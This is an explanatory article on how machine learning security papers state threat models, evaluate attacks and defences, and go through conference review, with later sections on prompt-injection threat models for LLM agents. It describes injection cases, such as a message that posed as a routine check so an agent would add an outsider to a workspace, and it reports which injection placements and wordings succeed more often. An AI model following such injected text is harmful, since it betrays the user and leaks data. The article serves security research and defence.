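# How machine learning security papers report threat models, evaluations, ethics and artifacts

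## What a machine learning security paper claims, and who judges it

Machine learning security is the study of how people can attack software that learns from data, and how its builders can protect it. A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some models are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. Large language models (LLMs) produce text, and an LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it search the web, open files or send email. Researchers publish most of their work on these systems as conference papers. Most of these are either attack papers, whose main claim is that an attack works, or defence papers, whose main claim is that a protection holds.

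### The attacks that recur

*A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks into four types: evasion, poisoning, model stealing and inference. Jailbreaks and prompt injection have since emerged as attacks on LLMs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes all of these in a glossary intended to give the field a common vocabulary.

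In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a trained model's input, not the model itself. An altered input that makes the model misclassify it or otherwise misbehave is called an adversarial example. Researchers have used such inputs to make vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. The fast gradient sign method, an early way to create adversarial examples, calculates which direction of change in each pixel of an image raises the model's error, then moves every pixel a tiny step in that direction. Each step has little effect, but an image has thousands of pixels and the effects add up.

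Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds malicious examples to the training data or tampers with the training process itself. A backdoor is a special case in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wants only when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. For instance, an attacker could poison an image classifier so that it assigns a label of the attacker's choice to any picture containing a small white square. The model behaves as usual on pictures without the square, so the tampering is hard to notice.

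Other attackers want information. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with one disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. In model stealing, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction, the attacker tries to recover the model's design or its parameters, the numbers set during training.

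A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection exploits the way applications combine the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the task involves into one sequence that the LLM processes. Text from an untrusted source can therefore pass for an instruction from a trusted one. In direct prompt injection, the user types the injected instruction, for example to override the rules a shop gave its customer-service bot. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that an LLM agent reads while working for its user, who is usually the victim.

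The meanings of "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are not quite settled. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "jailbreak" when the user works against the model's designer, and "prompt injection" when somebody else works against the user. That leaves little room for direct prompt injection, where the user is the attacker. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues puts both jailbreaks and direct prompt injection in a wider class of attacks by the system's own user.

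Agents are especially exposed to indirect injection because they work in a loop. As *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the agent reads its instructions, chooses a tool, runs it, adds the result to the same memory that holds the instructions, and starts again. Every result can add an outsider's text to that memory. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues had collected by October 2025, 17 were on direct injection and 20 on indirect injection.

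### One example against every attacker

Researchers need only one working example to show that a system can fail, such as a doctored image that a classifier mislabels or an email that makes an assistant leak a file. A defence paper, by contrast, makes a claim about every attacker in some class, including those who have not yet thought of their attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack gets through.

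For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues give a common way to write down what the defender has to keep low:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

Here *x* is an ordinary input, *y* is its correct label, *f* is the model, and *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. The altered input *x′* can be any version of *x* whose distance *D* from the original is below a limit *ε*. The expectation sign averages the result over ordinary inputs. The maximum is harder to estimate than the average. Researchers can estimate an average from a few hundred samples, but they can usually only approach a maximum by searching for it, and a search that finds nothing could mean either that the defence is sound or that the search was poor.

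Random testing is little help in finding rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker does not choose inputs at random and may find one much sooner.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, found the same asymmetry across computer security as a whole. People can observe that a system is insecure, but they cannot establish by observation that it is secure, because a successful attack may still come. A mathematical proof does not remove this difficulty, because it assumes limits on what the attacker can do, for instance that nobody can carry out a certain computation in a feasible time, and a successful attack may show that an assumption was wrong. Cryptographers therefore state their assumptions openly and define security against all attackers within a stated limit,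 such as every attacker whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Herley also distinguishes two claims that are easily confused. One successful attack refutes the claim that a protection is enough. The claim that nobody is safe without the protection can't be refuted, because a critic would have to show that an unprotected system is secure, which no observation can do. So researchers who argue that every system needs their defence are on weaker ground than those who argue that their defence works, even though the claim of need may sound more modest.

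Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks tuned for the purpose. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported almost no successful attacks. One of the defences, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the agent does not lose sight of it. One successful attack message told the agent to add an outsider to a company's chat workspace, and presented this as a routine check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request did not prevent the attack because the message misled the agent about what the request required.

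A defence claim covers only the attackers in the paper's threat model, which states who the attacker is and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. If a paper promises protection against changes up to a certain size under one measure of distance, Carlini and colleagues do not count an attack that relies on a different measure as a break, though it may be valuable research. They argue that without a threat model, a defence claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

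One example can show that a flaw exists, but an attack paper usually also has to show how far the flaw reaches to be publishable. The 2026 *Call for Papers* for ACM CCS, one of the main security conferences, requires authors in its machine learning track to address how general and how practical an attack is. Under the same call, papers that only collect examples or trial-and-error probes are out of scope.

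### Where the papers appear and how review works

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where a programme committee of volunteer researchers reviews the submissions. The four most important security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Papers on attacks and defences also appear at the large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

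The two communities have different experience with attacks. According to Nasr and colleagues, people have devised most of the best attacks in computer security, using software as an aid. Machine learning researchers found early on that algorithms needing little compute broke the defences of image classifiers more reliably than any person could. They expected the same with LLMs, but as of 2025, skilled people still regularly outdid the automated attacks.

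The security conferences take machine learning papers only if they are mainly about security. USENIX, which runs the USENIX Security Symposium, wants a paper on robustness to present an adversary who deliberately degrades the system, and considers tolerance of random noise out of scope. The chairs of the NDSS Symposium may reject a paper without review if its contribution is mainly in AI. Authors who use machine learning as a tool, for example to detect phishing sites, have to submit under web security. A "systematization of knowledge" paper examines and organizes a whole area of research, without claiming a new attack or defence. Wang and colleagues wrote one on prompt injection. Of the four conferences, only ACM CCS does not accept such papers.

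The first of USENIX's two review cycles for 2027 follows the typical steps. Authors had to register a title, a list of authors and topics by 18 August 2026, and the paper was due a week later. They left their names off the paper because authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities during review. They had another three days to upload artifacts, meaning the code, data, models, prompts and scripts behind the results. The chairs of any of the four conferences can reject a paper without full review, which researchers call desk rejection.

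The remaining papers are reviewed in stages. The timetable set the first rejections for 6 October. Authors whose papers were not rejected then had a week in November to answer the reviewers' criticisms, a step called the rebuttal, and could expect a decision on 3 December, a hundred days after submission. Some papers are accepted on condition that a shepherd, who oversees the last changes, approves the revised text. Final versions are due on 14 January 2027, and the symposium takes place in August.

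Conferences differ in the options they allow between acceptance and rejection. At USENIX Security, reviewers can make acceptance conditional on clarifications or a franker discussion of limitations. ACM CCS offers a minor revision for papers that need changes such as a small extra experiment, after which the reviewers decide again. Only the NDSS Symposium offers a major revision, in which reviewers give the authors a list of tasks, which may include new experiments or proofs, to complete in three or four weeks.

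The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy can only accept or reject a paper, and a rejected paper must wait a year before it can be resubmitted. With each accepted paper, the symposium publishes a meta-review of fewer than 500 words, in which the committee explains why it accepted the work and what concerns remain. Authors may add a reply. Outsiders can therefore learn what reviewers doubted about a paper as well as that they accepted it.

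A reader may also find a paper before any reviewer has judged it, because most of these conferences let authors post a preprint, an early public version, during review.

### The parts of a paper

No rule fixes the order of a paper's parts, and authors often merge or split them. A typical paper runs roughly as follows.

| Part | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Abstract and introduction | What is the problem, and why does it matter? |
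| Background and related work | What did other researchers already know or try? |
| Threat model | Who is the attacker, and what does the attacker want, know and have the power to do? |
| Method | How does the attack or the defence work? |
| Data and experimental set-up | On what material, and on which models, did the authors test it? |
| Evaluation | How often did the attack succeed or the defence hold, and at what cost? |
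| Limitations | Where might the results not apply? |
| Ethics statement | Whom could the research harm, and what did the authors do about it? |
| Artifacts | What can other people obtain in order to check the work? |

The parts of a paper depend on one another. ACM CCS, for example, asks that the evaluation follow from the threat model and the paper's motivating scenario, so that authors do not describe one attacker and then test against another. The main text is limited to twelve or thirteen pages, and details that authors move to an appendix may be published without any reviewer having read them. Of the four conferences, all but NDSS tell reviewers that they need not read optional or supplementary appendices.

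An invented example is a paper that proposes a defence for an email assistant, an LLM agent that reads a user's inbox, summarises messages, drafts replies, and sends or forwards mail on request. The assistant reads mail from anyone who knows the user's address. If a message tells it to forward the latest invoice to a stranger, it may obey, which would be a case of indirect prompt injection. The authors propose a filter in which a second, smaller model removes any passage that looks like an instruction from each incoming message before the assistant sees the rest. They send the protected assistant 100 emails with planted instructions, and it carries out none of them. Their abstract gives the result as "no successful injection in 100 attempts", and they submit the paper to one of the four security conferences.

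## What a threat model has to state

The abstract of the invented email paper reports no successful injection in 100 attempts but does not describe the attacker. A fraudster who has a copy of the filter would write quite different emails from one who does not know it exists. Authors describe the attacker in the threat model, which usually has four elements: the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy.

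### Where the template came from

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks along three axes. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic for break-ins. The first axis is influence. A causative attacker can tamper with the training data, while an exploratory attacker can only probe the finished model. The second axis, specificity, runs from trying to get one particular break-in past the system to trying to get any break-in past it. The third axis is the kind of damage. An integrity attack gets harmful traffic accepted as normal, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless.

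The same paper shows why exact assumptions matter. Barreno and colleagues analysed a simple detector that accepts any data point within a fixed radius of the average of its training data and keeps retraining on the points it has accepted. By submitting points at the edge of that radius, an attacker can drag the average towards something the detector should reject. The number of points this attack needs depends on the attacker's share of the training data. If the attacker supplies all of it, their formula gives a minimum of three points to move the average by two radii. If the detector starts with *N* honest points, the minimum becomes *N*(e² − 1), or about 6,400 points when *N* is 1,000.

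Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added privacy violations to the third axis and discussed the attacker's capabilities and knowledge separately. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) linked these elements to strategy. If the attacker acts rationally, the goal, knowledge and capabilities together determine the best attack, which researchers can work out and simulate. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, set out all four elements in order. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, describe the same four as the elements of a threat model in machine learning, and NIST's 2025 taxonomy still arranges attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

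### The four elements

A complete description of the attacker's goal states the violation (integrity, availability or privacy) and how specific it is. Biggio and Roli distinguish two kinds of specificity that authors often conflate. The first is whether the attacker wants the model to fail on a particular input, such as one stop sign, or on any input. The second is whether the attacker needs a particular error, such as the model classifying the stop sign as a speed limit sign, or whether any error will do. Some papers use "targeted" for the first kind and some for the second, so the word alone is ambiguous. The goal can also include effects outside the model. For example, a phishing page has to fool the person reading it as well as the detector.

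Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data, the features (the input properties the model uses), the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. For each one, authors should state whether the attacker has it, has part of it, or can find a substitute. An attacker without the parameters can often collect similar data, train a surrogate model on it, and attack the surrogate, hoping that inputs that fool it will also fool the target.

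The attacker's knowledge makes a clear difference in an attack that Huang and colleagues describe on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns which words are typical of spam. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to filter out the user's legitimate mail. An attacker who knows only the victim's language has to include a whole dictionary. An attacker who knows which words are common in email can use a shorter list that works at least as well. An attacker who can guess some of the words in a particular message, such as a competitor's bid, can block just that message.

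Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the target system. Even in attacks that researchers describe as needing no knowledge, the attacker must have at least some idea of the kind of features the system uses. For example, padding a malicious program with code that never runs has no effect on a detector that watches what programs do when they run.

Authors describe an attacker's capabilities by stating what the attacker can change, by how much, and what the attacker can observe. Huang and colleagues distinguish two ways of limiting changes to data. In an insertion model, the attacker has complete control over a few items, like a spammer who can write anything but send only a limited number of messages. In an alteration model, the attacker can change every item but only slightly, like someone who adds traffic to a busy network. The application sets further limits. For example,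 the sender of an email controls its content, but not its exact route or arrival time.

A threat model has to give reasons for the limits it sets on the attacker. Huang and colleagues, for example, ruled out poisoning attacks on SpamBayes that required users to mark spam as legitimate, because users are hard to trick into doing that. They thought users were more likely to mark a scrambled but harmless message as spam, so they built their attack on that.

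Strategy is how the attacker uses the other three. Biggio and Roli describe how Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files in 2013 with the most aggressive method they could think of. The attack worked on only 0.025% of the files, and they suggested that the classifier's complicated, nonlinear structure was protecting it. But their method was suited to simpler, linear classifiers. Detectors of this kind were later evaded by an attack that followed the nonlinear classifier's own gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest. Šrndić and Laskov had taken the failure of one strategy as evidence that the detector itself was robust.

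### Evasion as an optimisation problem

For evasion attacks, all four elements fit into one expression. The attacker starts from an input *x* with correct label *y* and looks for a change *d* that makes the model *f* as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{d\in S} L(f(x+d),\,y)$$

This is the inner part of the robustness formula given earlier, with the change written out. The function *L* represents the goal. For example, an attacker who wants any wrong answer can maximise the model's score for the most likely wrong class minus its score for the right one. The model misclassifies the input once this difference is positive. The attacker's knowledge determines whether they can calculate with *f* itself or must use a surrogate. The set *S* contains every change the attacker can make, and the strategy is the procedure for searching *S*.

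The choice of *S*, the set of changes the attacker may make to an input, determines most of the threat model. If *S* contained every possible change, the attacker could replace a photograph of a stop sign with one of a speed limit sign, and the model would be correct to label it a speed limit sign. Every model would be secure if *S* allowed no changes at all. A claim of robustness is therefore meaningful only when *S* lies between these extremes, and its meaning depends on which *S* was chosen.

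In work on images, *S* is usually the set of all changes whose size, by some norm, is at most *ε*. A norm is a rule for reducing a change in many pixels to a single number. For example, in a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255, one attacker might change all 10,000 pixels by 2 units each, and another might change a single pixel by 200. The ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 200 for both. The ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any one pixel, is 2 for the first attacker and 200 for the second. The ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is 20,000 for the first and 200 for the second. The phrase "small changes" in a threat model is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean a limit of 10 in the ℓ∞ norm, which admits only the first attacker, or a limit of 1,000 in the ℓ₁ norm, which admits only the second.

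A norm bound is exact, other researchers can reuse it, and for small *ε* it is a fair guarantee that a person would still see the same picture. But it leaves out many changes that a person would also overlook. For example, shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large change in any of these norms. Some attackers also don't need to go unnoticed. A spammer only needs the message to arrive and be readable. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should differ as little as possible from the original. An attacker with a limit on how much an input may change will normally use all of it to make the wrong answer as certain as possible.

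They recommend testing at many values of *ε* and plotting the model's accuracy against them. In one such test, on a humanoid robot's object recognition, a defence that rejected unusual-looking inputs helped against small changes but failed against larger ones. The system mistook a bottle of laundry detergent for a cup, even though the altered image still looked nothing like one. Testing only at a single small *ε* would have missed this failure.

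Norms are poorly suited to data other than images. Changing one byte of a program can break it, while adding a megabyte of data at the end may do no harm. Malware papers therefore tend to define *S* as a set of permitted operations, such as inserting instructions that never run, and require that the modified program still do its damage. If the features are counts of certain instructions, this often means the attacker can only raise them. For an LLM agent such as the email assistant, *S* depends on which of the agent's inputs an outsider can write to.

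### Why defence papers assume an informed attacker

Defence papers usually assume that the attacker knows a great deal. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Huang and colleagues state this more generally, saying that security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. A defence that works only while its method is secret will fail once the method leaks.

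A well-informed attacker can always ignore the extra information and act as an uninformed one would. A defence that withstands the informed attacker therefore also withstands the uninformed one, provided that both have the same capabilities, but the reverse does not follow. This is why Biggio and Roli treat tests with perfect knowledge as the worst case. However, the argument applies to the best attack that an informed attacker could mount, and the attack used in an evaluation may be weaker.

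It is less obvious what should count as the key of a machine learning system. Barreno and colleagues assume that everyone knows the learning algorithm. Huang and colleagues agree, and add that attackers can often guess the features too, because many systems use standard ones. They find it more plausible that the training data is secret, since organisations often protect their users' data anyway. But Barreno and colleagues are unsure how much keeping the data secret helps, because anyone who understands the task knows roughly what the data must look like.

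Kerckhoffs's principle can be taken too far. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be unrealistically pessimistic to assume an attacker has the algorithm, the features and all the data, which would be enough to rebuild the exact classifier. Less informed attackers are the more likely threat in practice, and Apruzzese and colleagues reject the charge that research on defending against them violates the principle. Their case seems sound as long as a paper states which secret its defence relies on, so that readers can judge whether the defender could keep it and what would happen if it got out.

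### White-box, black-box and access

Many authors reduce the knowledge entry to a single label. Roughly, a white-box attacker knows the model's internals, a black-box attacker does not, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. Apruzzese and colleagues compared papers from the four security conferences and found that the labels meant different things in different papers. The definitions below are among those they quote, from papers by Co, Shan, Hui and Suya, each with colleagues.

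| Paper | Label | Knowledge of the model | Data or substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co and colleagues | White-box | Architecture and parameters | The training data |
| Shan and colleagues | White-box | Architecture and parameters | No access to the training data |
| Hui and colleagues | Grey-box | Almost everything, including architecture and training settings | No knowledge of the training data |
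| Co and colleagues | Black-box | None | No surrogate data |
| Suya and colleagues | Black-box | No knowledge of the parameters, but can send queries | Ready-made models for the same task |

Shan's white-box attacker is nearly the same as Hui's grey-box attacker. Suya's black-box attacker already has models that do the same task, which gives it a large advantage over Co's. A reader who compares the success rates of two attacks because both are labeled "black-box" could mistake that advantage for a better method.

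The word "access" causes similar problems. Shan and colleagues give their attacker "direct access" to the model without saying whether the attacker can read it or change it. Suya and colleagues say in one sentence both that their attacker has no access to the target model and that the attacker has access to it through an API, the interface programs use to send queries. Most papers that involve queries say only that the model returns "a probability". An attacker who sees the scores for all classes learns much more from each query than one who sees only the top score.

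Authors also tend not to say what the "box" in "white-box" or "black-box" includes. In practice, attackers face a whole system, in which other software may resize an image or unpack a file before the model processes it. An attacker who knows everything about the model but nothing about this preprocessing has only limited knowledge of the system.

Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to stop using labels such as "white-box" and "black-box". Researchers would instead state, for each component of the system, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero, and whether the attacker can read it, write to it or only send queries. They would also specify the form of the output, such as a label alone or a label with a score. "Evasion" would refer only to the goal of getting something malicious past a detector, by any method. Most machine learning papers use the word to mean changing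 an input after training, so a backdoor counts as poisoning even if its whole purpose is to get malware past a scanner.

These proposals make threat models longer, and the old labels are still widely used. An author can keep the label and still add the proposed details.

### What USENIX asks for

For its 2027 security symposium, USENIX requires papers on the security of machine learning to have a threat model that makes clear the envisioned attackers, the threat surfaces, and the generality and practicality of the attack. Threat surfaces are the parts of a system where an attack can come in, and USENIX stresses that these are not limited to the learning algorithm. The rule that a robustness paper must present a deliberate adversary is consistent with these requirements, because random noise has no goal or strategy and so is not an attacker.

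The USENIX list only partly matches the four classical elements. "Envisioned attackers" can cover goal, knowledge and capabilities, but USENIX does not name these separately, and an author could describe a criminal gang in detail without saying whether it has the model's parameters. Threat surfaces resemble an alternative template by Papernot and colleagues, which Pauling and colleagues summarise. That template consists of attack surface, capabilities and goals, and follows data from the sensors through processing and the model to whatever acts on the output. It therefore includes the parts of the system that are left out when threat models cover only the model, as Apruzzese and colleagues complain they tend to.

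None of the four elements corresponds to generality or practicality. Those are claims about the attack that authors have to support with evidence, whereas authors are free to choose their assumptions about the attacker's goal and knowledge. The list also omits strategy, presumably because the method section describes it. The safest course for authors is to state the four elements for every threat surface and then argue for generality and practicality separately.

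### A seven-part notation

In *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to make threat models uniform enough to combine, because they were interested in attackers who help each other. An attacker looking for an adversarial example may send a model thousands of queries and discard all the answers but one. Another attacker who wants to copy the model could use the discarded answers, so the two could share the cost of the queries or trade.

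In one experiment, an attacker tried to tell whether men made up 45% or 55% of the faces in a model's training data. The attack was right 70% of the time on average when it used surrogate models trained independently of the target, and 98% or 99% of the time when it used surrogates that an accomplice had extracted from the target. A threat model with a lone attacker can therefore understate what that attacker may learn.

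Their notation has seven parts:

- the objective, such as evasion or membership inference;
- the role, one of eight, from the owner of the data to the client who uses the finished model;
- the capability, which is "malicious" if the attacker departs from the role's prescribed procedure and "honest-but-curious" if the attacker only makes use of what the role reveals;
- the optimisation, meaning whether the attacker adjusts later queries to earlier answers;
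- the knowledge of the model, including the form of its output;
- the interaction, which ranges from no queries through one or a fixed number to unlimited queries;
- the knowledge of the data, including how far the attacker's own data overlap with the training data.

Duddu and colleagues keep the box labels but define them, and they list data separately, which prevents the disagreement between Co and Shan. Machine learning researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer targeted the particular defence under test. Duddu and colleagues consider this a misuse. They assume that every attacker knows the defence and reserve "adaptive" for attackers who learn from the model's responses, so readers now have to check which meaning a paper intends.

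The notation also has no place for the set *S*. An attacker who may add a few bytes to a file and one who may rewrite it completely can have identical entries in all seven parts. The notation is useful for comparing what attackers know and how they interact with a model, but authors have to state separately what the attacker may change.

### A malware classifier, before and after

Suppose a paper on an antivirus product contains this threat model: "We consider a black-box attacker with access to the classifier who makes small changes to malware in order to evade detection." Every phrase can be read in several ways. A complete version, with invented details, might look like this.

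| Element | Complete entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get one particular ransomware program labelled "benign" on any customer's computer (an integrity violation). The program must still encrypt the victim's files. |
| Knowledge | Perfect for the features and the model's architecture, which the vendor has published, and for the step that unpacks compressed files. Zero for the parameters and for the vendor's training files. The attacker has 50,000 other labelled programs from public collections. |
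| Capabilities: changes | Add data, or code that never runs, up to 20% of the file's original size. The attacker cannot remove code, and cannot write to the model or its training data. |
| Capabilities: observation | Query a purchased copy of the product with up to 1,000 files. Each query returns only "malicious" or "benign". |
| Strategy | Train a surrogate on the 50,000 programs, search for additions that fool it, try the best candidates on the purchased copy, and use the answers to improve the next ones. |

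Other researchers could now repeat the attack, and a reader can question individual entries, such as whether 1,000 queries is realistic. If the vendor moved the classifier to its own servers and blocked any account that submitted malware, the attacker might get only one attempt. The vague version would still fit, but in the notation of Duddu and colleagues, the interaction entry would change from a fixed number of queries to one, and the second half of the strategy would become impossible.

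A defence paper would have to alter some of the table's entries. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, it would give the attacker the classifier's parameters and a full description of the defence, but leave the goal and the permitted changes as they are. The strategy would also have to change, because an attacker who has the parameters no longer needs a surrogate and can search for additions on an exact copy of the protected classifier, without any limit on queries.

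## Threat models for LLM agents

The template of goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy still applies to LLM agents, but authors have more to write under each heading. A malware classifier takes in one file and returns a label, while an LLM agent takes in text from several people, acts through tools, and may carry notes from one session to the next.

The user of an agent may be the attacker, as in direct injection, or the victim, as in indirect injection. A defence built for one case can be useless in the other. For example, a tool filter has the agent select the tools it needs for the user's request, then blocks the rest before the agent reads any outside content. If an honest user asks for a summary, injected instructions can't make the agent send mail. The filter doesn't stop a malicious user, who can request a task that needs the mail tool.

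Agents also differ from classifiers in what counts as harm. A classifier's label is right or wrong whoever supplied the file, whereas an agent should forward an invoice if the user asks but not if a stranger does. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) calls a harmful statement by a chatbot a content failure and a harmful act by an agent an authorization failure. A threat model for an agent therefore has to state what the user has authorized as well as what the attacker wants.

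LLM agents also have more places to attack. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a language model and a harness, the software that chooses what text the model receives and turns its output into actions. An attacker might reach either of these, or what lies outside them: web pages, emails and other content, a stored memory, and installed skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code.

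### What the authors have to settle

Assets are the things the defender wants to protect. Narisetty and colleagues name the integrity of actions that have consequences, such as payments, and the confidentiality of any data the agent can reach. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, assess each tool separately. They treat tools that only read, such as a database query, as the attacker's way in, and tools that change something as the targets. Their ratings of possible harm range from 3 for writing a file to 9 for changing the settings of industrial equipment and 10 for sending out confidential data. Because each rating applies to a tool, writing a false report to a permitted file scores 3 however much damage the report does.

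Each input channel needs a trust label. In their survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues label the system prompt and the user's prompt as trusted and tool results as untrusted. They label document databases and training data as partially trusted, because most researchers trust them but some study attacks through them. Narisetty and colleagues are stricter and treat retrieved documents and stored memory as untrusted. For an agent that searches a company wiki, the label for retrieved documents determines whether a malicious wiki page counts as an attack or is outside the paper's scope.

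A trust label can also be wrong. When a user pastes part of a web page into a request, a stranger's text gets the trust meant for the user. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) does not count a calendar as a trusted source if outsiders can add invitations to it, even though it looks like the user's own data.

Authors should then say which part of a channel the attacker can write to. In an example from *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker posts a doctor's review and controls its text, but not the reviewer's name or the rating. Across the agents tested, attacks succeeded more often through fields that can hold almost anything, such as a tweet, than through narrow ones, such as the name of an event. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that injections near the end of a tool's output worked best, with success rates of up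 to 70% against GPT-4o. An attacker who can write only the first line of a long document is therefore weaker than one who can write the last.

The attacker may also see more than the agent's replies. In 28 of the survey's 37 attack papers, the attacker had only black-box access to the model, but Wang and colleagues point out that agents also reveal their state through logs, stored memory and the visible effects of commands. Dongol defines attackers by what they can see. An event-level attacker sees the content and order of the messages that reach it. A step-level attacker also sees when each step happens, for example by timing replies. An attacker "with views" also learns which requests the agent's safeguards refused, perhaps from an error message.

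As with classifiers, a defence paper should normally assume that the attacker knows the defence. Smaller details the attacker knows can also affect the success rate. Debenedetti and colleagues addressed their injected messages to the model by name and signed them with the user's name. The attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time when both names were correct and 45.8% of the time when generic wording replaced the names, but below 24% of the time when either name was wrong. An attacker who emails a victim usually knows the victim's name but may have to guess the model.

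Researchers who study LLM agents must decide whether to assume that the model obeys the attacker, a choice with no close counterpart for classifiers. They can test a real model and count how often it obeys, or assume the worst. Dongol lets the attacker choose which texts the model treats as instructions and when it follows them. Aljumaily and colleagues define five attackers and assume that the model always obeys the strongest one.

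The worst-case assumption suits defences that work outside the model, such as a monitor that checks every tool call. A monitor should hold even if the attacker controls everything the model proposes. Defences that rely on the model's cooperation, such as spotlighting, fail by definition under this assumption. Spotlighting marks untrusted text and asks the model not to follow instructions in it. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, spotlighting combined with a detector cut the success of single disguised attacks from 63% to 7%. With a model that always obeys the attacker's instructions, every attack succeeded. That last result follows from the assumption, so it isn't evidence of how spotlighting performs on a real model.

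Testing a real model has the opposite weakness, because the result may not carry over to another model. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) therefore records whether a defence removes the dangerous text before the model receives it or only labels it. In one test, a document search returned another customer's secret along with an instruction to reveal it. Two small models revealed the secret in 3 of 16 runs with no defence, and in 9 of 16 when markers labelled the text as data. They never revealed it when the defence deleted the other customer's record. Sixteen runs is a small sample, but of these two defences, only deletion would still work with a model more likely to follow the instruction.

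The last item is what the attacker cannot reach, which usually includes the model's weights, the system prompt and the code that enforces the defence. Aljumaily and colleagues add the code of the tools and the channel through which a person approves actions. Dongol lists seven assumptions about how the agent is deployed. One is that every tool call and every reading of untrusted content passes through the monitor, which is false for an agent with an unsupervised browser. Another is that a new session erases everything the model retained from untrusted content, which is false for an agent that carries memories between sessions.

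### Four threat models from 2026

The four papers compared here have different purposes. Alpay and Alpay offer a benchmark that tests whether outside text can change an agent's task, extract a secret or make the agent choose a forbidden tool. Narisetty and colleagues evaluate a defence that restricts the agent's actions from outside the model. Dongol proves theorems about agents that fix a plan before they read anything untrusted. Ruan and colleagues present a defence that rewrites its own rules after each failure and test it in four scenarios.

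| Item | Alpay and Alpay | Narisetty and colleagues | Dongol | Ruan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Honest | Honest, but may paste in untrusted text | Honest | Attacker in direct injection, honest in the other scenarios |
| Attacker writes to | Retrieved content and tool results | At least one untrusted channel | Untrusted content that the agent reads | The request, outside content, memory or a skill, depending on the scenario |
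| Attacker's adaptation | None: fixed attacks | Knows the defence and adapts to it | Chooses the worst model behaviour in advance | Adapts only in tests of direct injection |
| Model's obedience | As observed | As observed | As the attacker chooses | As observed |
| Attacker succeeds if | A marker, secret or forbidden action appears in the output | An unauthorised action takes effect or data leaks | The injection reveals something the task itself could not | An unauthorised action, disclosure or change occurs |
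| Out of reach | System prompt, defence and weights | Weights and enforcement layer | Plan, monitor and trusted inputs | Weights and harness |

All four papers include indirect injection, and none lets the attacker alter the model's weights or the defence. They differ most on what counts as a successful attack, so the same defence can pass under one paper's definition and fail under another's. If an injection causes the model to propose a forbidden email and a monitor blocks it, Alpay and Alpay count the attack as successful because their benchmark counts proposed actions, but Narisetty and colleagues would not call it a breach. Alpay and Alpay also count an injection that only puts a marker into a summary, whereas the defences that Narisetty and colleagues study do not prevent harm done by text alone.

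Dongol's definition of success needs more explanation. It compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. Take two runs, *r*₁ and *r*₂, that start from different secrets. The agent leaks the difference between these secrets if

$$\mathrm{Act}(r_1)=\mathrm{Act}(r_2)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Obs}(r_1)\neq \mathrm{Obs}(r_2)$$

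Here Act is what the attacker sends and Obs is what the attacker sees. A pair of secrets leaks if the attacker sends the same thing in both runs but sees different results, and so can tell the secrets apart. The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent also leaks every pair that the real agent leaks, though perhaps in response to a different message.

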